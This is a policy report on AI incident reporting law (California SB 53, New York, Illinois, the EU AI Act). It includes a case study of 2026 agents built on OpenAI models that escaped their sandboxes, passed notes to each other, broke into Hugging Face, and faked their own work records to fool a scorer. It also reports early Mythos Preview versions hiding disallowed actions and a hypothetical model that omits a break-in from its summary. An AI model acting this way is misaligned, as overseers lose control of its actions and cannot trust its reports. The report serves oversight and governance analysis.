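# Incident reporting, capability disclosure and pre-agreed red lines in the governance of advanced AI

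## The three tools and the problem of hidden danger

Incident reporting, capability disclosure and pre-agreed red lines are three tools for governing the most capable AI systems. In incident reporting, a company tells an authority when something has gone wrong. In capability disclosure, it tells a regulator, an evaluator or the public what a model can do, even if it has not released the model. A red line is a limit that the parties agree on before anyone reaches it, and crossing it is either forbidden or requires a stated response. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

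Parts of this are already law. In September 2025 California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called it the first state law of its kind to pass. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules in the AI Act.

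The tools exist because frontier developers use new models inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, well before most outsiders can examine them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), several later models from OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have gone into internal use first. The dates are unusually clear for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and test results, internal use began on February 24. Anthropic published the card on April 7. For those six weeks, staff were using early versions of a model that, in the company's own tests, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Some outside testers chosen by Anthropic, including government organisations, also had access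 before publication.

A release does not always close the gap either. In June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two forms, one for general use with its riskiest abilities blocked and one for a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Other models may never be released. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and the interviewees also named pressures against keeping models private, such as the need to earn money from them and a culture of boasting about them.

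A released product generates evidence that the company doesn't control, such as user complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage, but internal use generates none of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators therefore need information to oversee internal use, but could compel companies to provide it only if that oversight already existed. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

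### Two concealers

The company itself has several reasons to stay quiet, including competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November 2026 essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). When the gap is that small, even a minor disclosure can help a rival. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that shifts much of its computing power to internal use. Competitors who learned of the shift might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. The best models are also worth more in-house once they can do research. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) asks why a company would sell its rivals the tool that speeds up its own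 work.

Embarrassment is harder to prevent than the loss of trade secrets. A company can protect its secrets by giving the public a summary and the regulator the details, but, as Charnock and colleagues concede, no such arrangement stops the regulator from disliking what it reads. Liability also gives companies a reason to hide known dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recalls that tobacco manufacturers publicly stressed uncertainty from 1954 onwards while their own research confirmed the harm. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out, and the 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The report explicitly does not ascribe the same motives to AI companies. Their incentive is still similar, because a plaintiff could use an internal document that records a known danger.

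The AI system may also conceal information by misreporting what it has done or can do, for instance by performing below its real ability in a test. "Concealment" here describes the behaviour and its effect on the people relying on the system, and need not imply anything about a mind. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them. The company found no clear case in the final version. It also concluded that the early versions were taking shortcuts on tasks users had set, rather than pursuing a separate hidden goal.

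That rate is very low, fewer than one interaction in 100,000, and the evidence is fairly reassuring about this model. But Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first used them internally. A rule that punishes a company for lying does not help when the company is itself mistaken, because an honest developer can file an incomplete report if its own system has left something out.

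### When hiding becomes decisive

Hiding a danger usually delays a response without preventing it. Decisive concealment is hiding that lasts until outsiders lose either the ability to detect the danger or the separate ability to reverse it.

Outsiders lose detection when the evidence has gone or when no test they can run would reveal the danger. For example, an AI system might behave well whenever it is examined, in a company where other AI systems write and check the logs. A shutdown might still fix everything, but nobody outside would know to order it. Outsiders lose the power to reverse harm when they can do nothing about it, even if they know exactly what is wrong. Thieves may have copied the model to machines beyond any court's reach, or the system may be running copies of itself where nobody can switch them off. Detection can also come too late to reverse the harm, as it did for smokers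 who had died of lung cancer before the facts about tobacco came out.

Better tests and better records help with detection but do little for reversal, which depends on someone with the authority to intervene doing so while it can still work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection and reversal could both be lost at once. A company automates its AI research with a system that, unknown to the company, is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Through that work, the system gains access to more and more resources and helps build its successors.

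The most direct evidence of how close this is comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR also expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding applies only to early 2026. Researchers disagree about whether warning signs will keep appearing as systems improve.

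### One example, three tools

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has trained a model for long programming tasks. Its engineers have used the model for five weeks, and the public does not know it exists. One night the model gets stuck on a task and uses a password it came across to enter a supplier's server and fetch a file. Its summary of the night's work omits this.

A duty to report incidents requires Larkfield to tell a government office what happened. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it, so the break-in to the supplier's server qualifies even if nobody lost anything. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a similar break-in attempt at a hospital that a firewall stopped. Bommasani and colleagues say the designer of a reporting system has to specify which events count, what a report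 must contain, who must or may file one, and who gets to read it. A report describes only what has already happened, so if the model had stayed within its limits that night, Larkfield would have had nothing to file, even though the model would have been just as capable of breaking in.

Capability disclosure covers that case. Larkfield tells a regulator or an outside tester that, in Larkfield's own trials, an unreleased model broke into eight out of ten company networks unaided. It can disclose this even if nothing has gone wrong. The information describes the model's present state and goes out of date quickly, because a developer can keep training a model that it uses internally from one week to the next. Disclosure also doesn't commit anyone to anything. The regulator may find the result alarming but have no agreed idea of what to do next.

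A red line specifies in advance what happens next. Suppose that a year earlier, Larkfield and the regulator had agreed that if any model broke into more than half of a fixed set of test networks, the company would cut it off from the internet and suspend internal use until an outside tester had approved new safeguards. The test result is the trigger condition, the observable fact that counts as reaching the line. The advantage of agreeing early is that neither party knew yet whose model would cross the line first or what a suspension would cost, and neither had a half-finished product to defend. The weakness is that they had to guess, a year ahead, which test would matter.

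### Five links

In each version of the story, the outcome depends on the same five steps, and if any one fails, the others achieve nothing. Someone must notice the event or ability, someone must recognise that it is important, and someone must tell an outsider. Someone must then judge that it meets a condition, either a definition in a statute or a trigger in an agreement. Finally, someone who is able to act must do so.

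The three tools fail in different ways. Whether a company notices a danger depends partly on where it looks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then partly restored access. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also began during internal testing that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model that accessed external systems during the tests.

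People can look in the right place and still fail to recognise a danger. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw behaviour loosely similar to the later incidents and was somewhat concerned, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. ExxonMobil looked for a danger and recognised it, but failed at the next step, which was to disclose it. Its researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy that Bommasani and colleagues put at 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Unclear wording can also prevent anyone from judging whether a condition has been met. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws make duties concerning internal use depend on terms such as "extensively", which neither law defines.

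Researchers had warned for years about weak security on the early internet when, in 1988, a student's self-copying program got into 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained because policymakers dealt with individual incidents and did not address the network's design.

If each of the five links holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If four links are perfect and the fifth holds only one time in five, the chain also holds one time in five, however much is spent on the other four. Adding a second, independent chain at 59%, through a whistleblower or an outside tester, would raise the chance that at least one holds to about 83%. In practice, the chains are rarely independent. The whistleblower and the compliance department read the same logs,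 so if an AI system has kept something out of those logs, both chains break at the same place.

The outside bodies differ in their powers. In California, companies send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general can seek penalties, as Brookings, another think tank, explains. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, largely with access that developers grant voluntarily. METR has no legal powers and works by agreement with the companies.

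### "Trust but verify"

An outsider who receives information from a developer still has to decide how far to believe it. One answer, now known as "trust but verify", comes from the California Report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and Bommasani and colleagues completed in June 2025. The report starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific report: a government may choose useless measures if it acts early on thin evidence, or act too late if it waits for better evidence. Developers hold much of the missing evidence, including, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety problems that arise during development and the results of internal tests. The California Report would therefore rely on developers for their expertise and have them disclose what they know, while independent evaluators check their claims.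 It would also give whistleblowers and outside researchers legal protection, so that information can come from other sources.

SB 53 is the main attempt to put this into practice. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper also criticize the lack of verification, since the state receives confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test data. Even Singer, Ziosi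 and colleagues, who regard the law as a critical first step, want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Outside verification has been useful where it has been tried. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) argues that, for the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than the usual check on a single model at its public release. Its trial of that approach in early 2026 examined the four participating companies more deeply than earlier evaluations had, and the companies had no right to veto the public report. But participation was voluntary. METR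 let each company redact non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public being told.

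## What developers must report, to whom and how fast

California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, and New York and Illinois copied its definition of a reportable event.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Many of the law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, but the reporting duty has no revenue threshold. It also applies whether or not the company has released the model, so the imaginary developer Larkfield would have to report incidents involving its unreleased model if that model crossed the computing threshold.

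### California's four categories

SB 53 never defines "incident" in general. What a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised.
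3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer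 or user.

The first three categories all require actual harm, so SB 53 would not oblige a developer to report the theft of its model's weights until somebody had been hurt, however dangerous the model. The developer might never learn of the injury because, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out, it can detect the theft but not the harm, which occurs outside its own systems.

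The legislature chose this wording. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators met opponents' concerns partly by narrowing some categories to events that actually result in harm. The change is in tension with the law's own findings, which present incident reporting as a way for government to respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge.

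Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it applies only if all of its conditions are met. The break-in at Larkfield's supplier, which the model left out of its summary, meets one of them, because nobody was testing the model for deception. But the omission might have been just a poor summary rather than a deceptive technique, and it might not have subverted Larkfield's monitoring if the logs still recorded everything. The episode would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which is hard to conclude from one file on one server. Larkfield's lawyers could advise in good faith that the company had nothing to report. If the model had openly listed the same break-in in its summary, the fourth category would almost certainly not apply.

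Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event was deceptive, or shows increased risk, without the information that a report is supposed to bring out. This seems right, and it makes the definition poor at catching early warnings. A company that stops at the first innocent explanation may never discover a duty to report that a thorough investigation could have revealed.

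### Deadlines, content and readers

A Californian developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it leaves out some emergencies. For example, it does not cover a theft of weights that seems about to cause a death but has not yet hurt anyone, unless the deception category applies.

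Under SB 53, the reporting form needs to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, hand over logs or describe its response. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but isn't required to. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how the company detected the event, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before and whether any harm was continuing.

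Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Journalists and researchers cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

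Starting in 2027, everyone else will get an annual summary in which Cal OES anonymises and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. Because few companies train models above the computing threshold, a summary detailed enough to be useful might well identify the company concerned, so the published versions will probably be vague.

California may not receive every report. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then complies with SB 53 by doing so.

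### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version had tied safety incidents to critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The revised act uses California's four categories instead. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three reporting duties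 in force.

Both newer laws set much shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but reasonable belief is the only trigger. Both laws keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

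When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an event at Larkfield does qualify, an engineer sees strong evidence of it on March 3, 2027, and the company finishes its investigation on March 10. If March 3 is the date of reasonable belief, reports are due in New York and Illinois by March 6. In California, Larkfield could argue that it only "discovered" the incident when the investigation ended, and file on March 25. A reasonable-belief standard also makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off its conclusion that an incident occurred.

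New York's reports will go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The required content is about as limited as California's, but New York's office can make rules and may consider requiring more, including information from after an incident, so reports could become more detailed without new legislation. Both states also set stricter conditions than California for reporting under federal rules instead. New York requires copies of any reports that developers file under an approved federal rule, while Illinois will accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

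Both states require smaller frontier developers to report, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. Both also exempt the reports from public records requests. Reports of a single event could end up in three state offices, each with its own confidentiality rules. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

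### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models and the makers of high-risk AI systems. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale damage. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

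A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most of these still require harm, but it can be much more ordinary than in California. One person's death can count even if a model led to it only indirectly, whereas under SB 53 a death counts only if it results from tampering with or theft of the weights, loss of control, or a catastrophe.

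Article 55 sets no number of days, only "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
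- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

Developers must report incidents involving infrastructure or deaths if they reasonably suspect that the model was the cause. The Code gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach, although the Act's own definition of an incident doesn't mention such breaches. This deadline applies to a theft even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to an injury.

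The reports must also contain far more detail. The first must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities, all to the best of the provider's knowledge. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it must add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The European Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal reserves judgement on whether that will hold in practice and notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

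Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products and services in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A survey of national rules from August 2026 still lists Article 73 as in force. Both could be correct if the article applies but the rules that define what it covers do not. In practice, providers of high-risk systems have little to report under it yet.

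*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. So if a hiring tool failed because of a flaw in its underlying model, the AI Office and a national authority might each have only part of the relevant information. The Commission wants its approach to match the Common Reporting Framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The framework offers a shared format for describing AI incidents, which would make records easier to compare, but it does not require companies to file reports.

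The duties compare as follows:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Public summary | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly from 2028 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
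| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2029 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty to publish | In force |
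| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities; AI Office for some providers | Graded by type of incident | No duty to publish | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The rest of the world

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the survey that lists Article 73 as in force, covers places that host no frontier developer of their own, among them the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Japan. It leaves out the United States and China. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some kind of report. The other 78 are confirmed absences, where the researchers looked for a rule and established that there was none. That ratio depends partly on how the researchers divided the material into records, so the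 count by jurisdiction is easier to interpret. Eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty at all, and France and Germany have only the EU's.

Most of the 27 provisions are weak. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers it, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions state both a time limit and a consequence. Two are EU rules, Article 73 and a related article added by the Digital Omnibus, and the third is a Brazilian rule on the use of generative AI in the courts. Even Article 55 fails this test, because "without undue delay" does not specify when a provider is in breach. That is a little strict, since the AI Office could surely treat a six-month delay as undue, but it would have to argue the point, which it would not need to do with a fixed deadline. Outside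 the EU, no AI provider in the sample has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents.

Several governments route AI incidents through reporting channels built for other purposes. India uses its national computer emergency team, whose guidelines set a six-hour deadline, and South Korea uses its financial supervisor. This saves time and gives the job to an office that knows how to handle reports. But these channels usually keep their original reporting criteria, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

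The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method, scoring the public arrangements of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Harm or near miss

Legislators have reasons to prefer a trigger based on harm. A court can establish that an injury occurred, whereas a near miss depends on what could have happened. Harm is also rare, so a small state office could read all the reports. Near misses might be very common. Anthropic said that early versions of Mythos Preview hid disallowed actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At just under that rate, a company running a million interactions a day would have almost ten such events to report daily, most of them trivial.

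The drawback is that the government learns of a danger only after it has done damage, often when it is already in the news. This defeats the purpose of reporting when the harm might be irreversible. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for reporting before harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and its effects. These conditions are sensible for deciding what is urgent, but as a legal trigger they share a weakness with California's fourth category, because the developer has to estimate the risk before it knows whether it must report.

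Under existing attempts to cover near misses, much depends on who judges whether one is important enough to report. The EU's Code defines near misses, but according to Schwab and colleagues, one reaches the AI Office mainly if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the model's safety case. The provider then updates its safety documents rather than filing an incident report. Under South Korea's guidelines, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that has occurred or may occur if it risks growing into a systemic problem, with no further test of importance. These guidelines are more demanding, but they are voluntary and cover one industry.

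Arnold and Llerena would set broad triggers for reports that are quick to write, such as those that take an hour, and reserve narrow triggers for more onerous disclosures. The broad triggers would cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The most severe events would still need a fast response, but companies could report many of the others periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form. This handles the volume of reports fairly well but does less to limit discretion, since whether an event is "unexpected" is also a matter of opinion.

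A law can reduce that discretion by naming events that a company can recognise without estimating their consequences. The Code already does this by setting a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, and Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. Theft is easier to define than loss of control. A law could also name any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computer system. Larkfield would then have to report the break-in at its supplier whether or not the model had mentioned it.

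## How the reporting duties performed in the incidents of 2026

California's reporting duty took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU's duty for the makers of the most capable models was also in force when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July. This incident is the best test of whether these duties reveal a danger in time, because both OpenAI and an outside team published detailed accounts of it on August 26.

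The two accounts differ in scope. The outside team, two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research, mostly examined the events of July 7 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May and June.

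### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments many of which had no internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were now exchanging messages, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

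Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. This is the first time anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed the problem. The company does not explain what the team did with the observation, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage in July.

A second warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before.

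Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. The next day responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server with the known flaws blocked, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

On July 10 an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure by July 12. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test was scored.

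Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and on July 20 it found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. It announced its role on July 21. The July 19 alert concerned activity that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI made the connection partly by luck.

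The public waited longer to learn how the incident began. OpenAI first explained the May notes at a conference in Las Vegas in early August, as Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, at least for July 5, because by then staff had twice seen agents using the server to communicate and had just found an administrator-level break-in, yet the company restarted the tests two days later.

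### Testing the facts against California's definition

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident do not apply. The categories for tampering with model weights and for loss of control require death or bodily injury, and there was none. The category for catastrophic harm covers conduct of this kind, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model evading its developer's control, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

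The first condition for the remaining category, deception, is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena found this arguable in July because public accounts did not show whether the agents had hidden anything.

Wijk and colleagues supplied that evidence a month later. Agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work because they wrongly expected the scorer to check them for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful, small-scale fakery. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff, but both the scorer and the records belonged to OpenAI, so the first condition now looks much easier to meet.

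The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. This exemption is narrower than some coverage suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena read the facts, ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company.

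Arnold and Llerena regard the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, as the hardest. Most improvements in a model's abilities add some catastrophic risk, and an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" and written that its models are reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". OpenAI has thereby partly conceded the point, though its lawyers could still dispute whether the terms "materially" and "catastrophic" apply.

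California's officials settled the matter earlier and with less argument. At a legislative hearing on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but not which condition it had failed to meet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was questioning him, listed the thresholds as computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and a billion dollars. Neither mentioned deception, the only category that could have applied. Snow acknowledged that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack, and that the state's information came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's witness declined to classify the event until the company had finished investigating.

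Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't answer the question about deception. The evidence on that question became stronger after the hearing.

A duty to report would have made little difference for the July events alone. A 15-day deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the events publicly. California's short form would not have required information about earlier incidents, so a complete and punctual filing could have omitted what happened in May.

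### A near-miss duty in May

If California had also required developers to report near misses, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on June 15, assuming OpenAI made its discovery on May 31, the latest day that "late May" allows. That is 25 days before July 10, when the agents began using Hugging Face credentials for the intrusion. The result depends heavily on which warning the 15 days are counted from, as the following dates show, with the number of days before or after July 10 in brackets.

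| Warning treated as discovery | 15-day deadline | 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sighting, by May 31 | June 15 (25 before) | June 3 (37 before) |
| Alert of June 27 | July 12 (2 after) | June 30 (10 before) |
| Investigation of July 5 | July 20 (10 after) | July 8 (2 before) |

California's deadline would have been early enough only if the duty had already applied in May. The 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have chosen would have produced a report before the intrusion in every case, although two days is hardly enough time for an official to read it and act.

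A report on June 15 would have made a difference only if it changed what OpenAI did. Cal OES would have received a date, a reason and a short statement, perhaps that agents in a training run had exchanged messages through a software server and reached the internet without permission. Someone in the office would have had to understand why that mattered, although OpenAI's own specialists had not fully understood it. That person would then have had to persuade the company to act, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to halt a test.

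OpenAI would also have had to choose the right remedy. On July 5 its responders knew far more than any June report could have contained. They fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents got out through another one within days. After July 20 OpenAI went much further and removed the package server from the research environment. It seems very unlikely that an emergency management office would have demanded this in June based on one paragraph.

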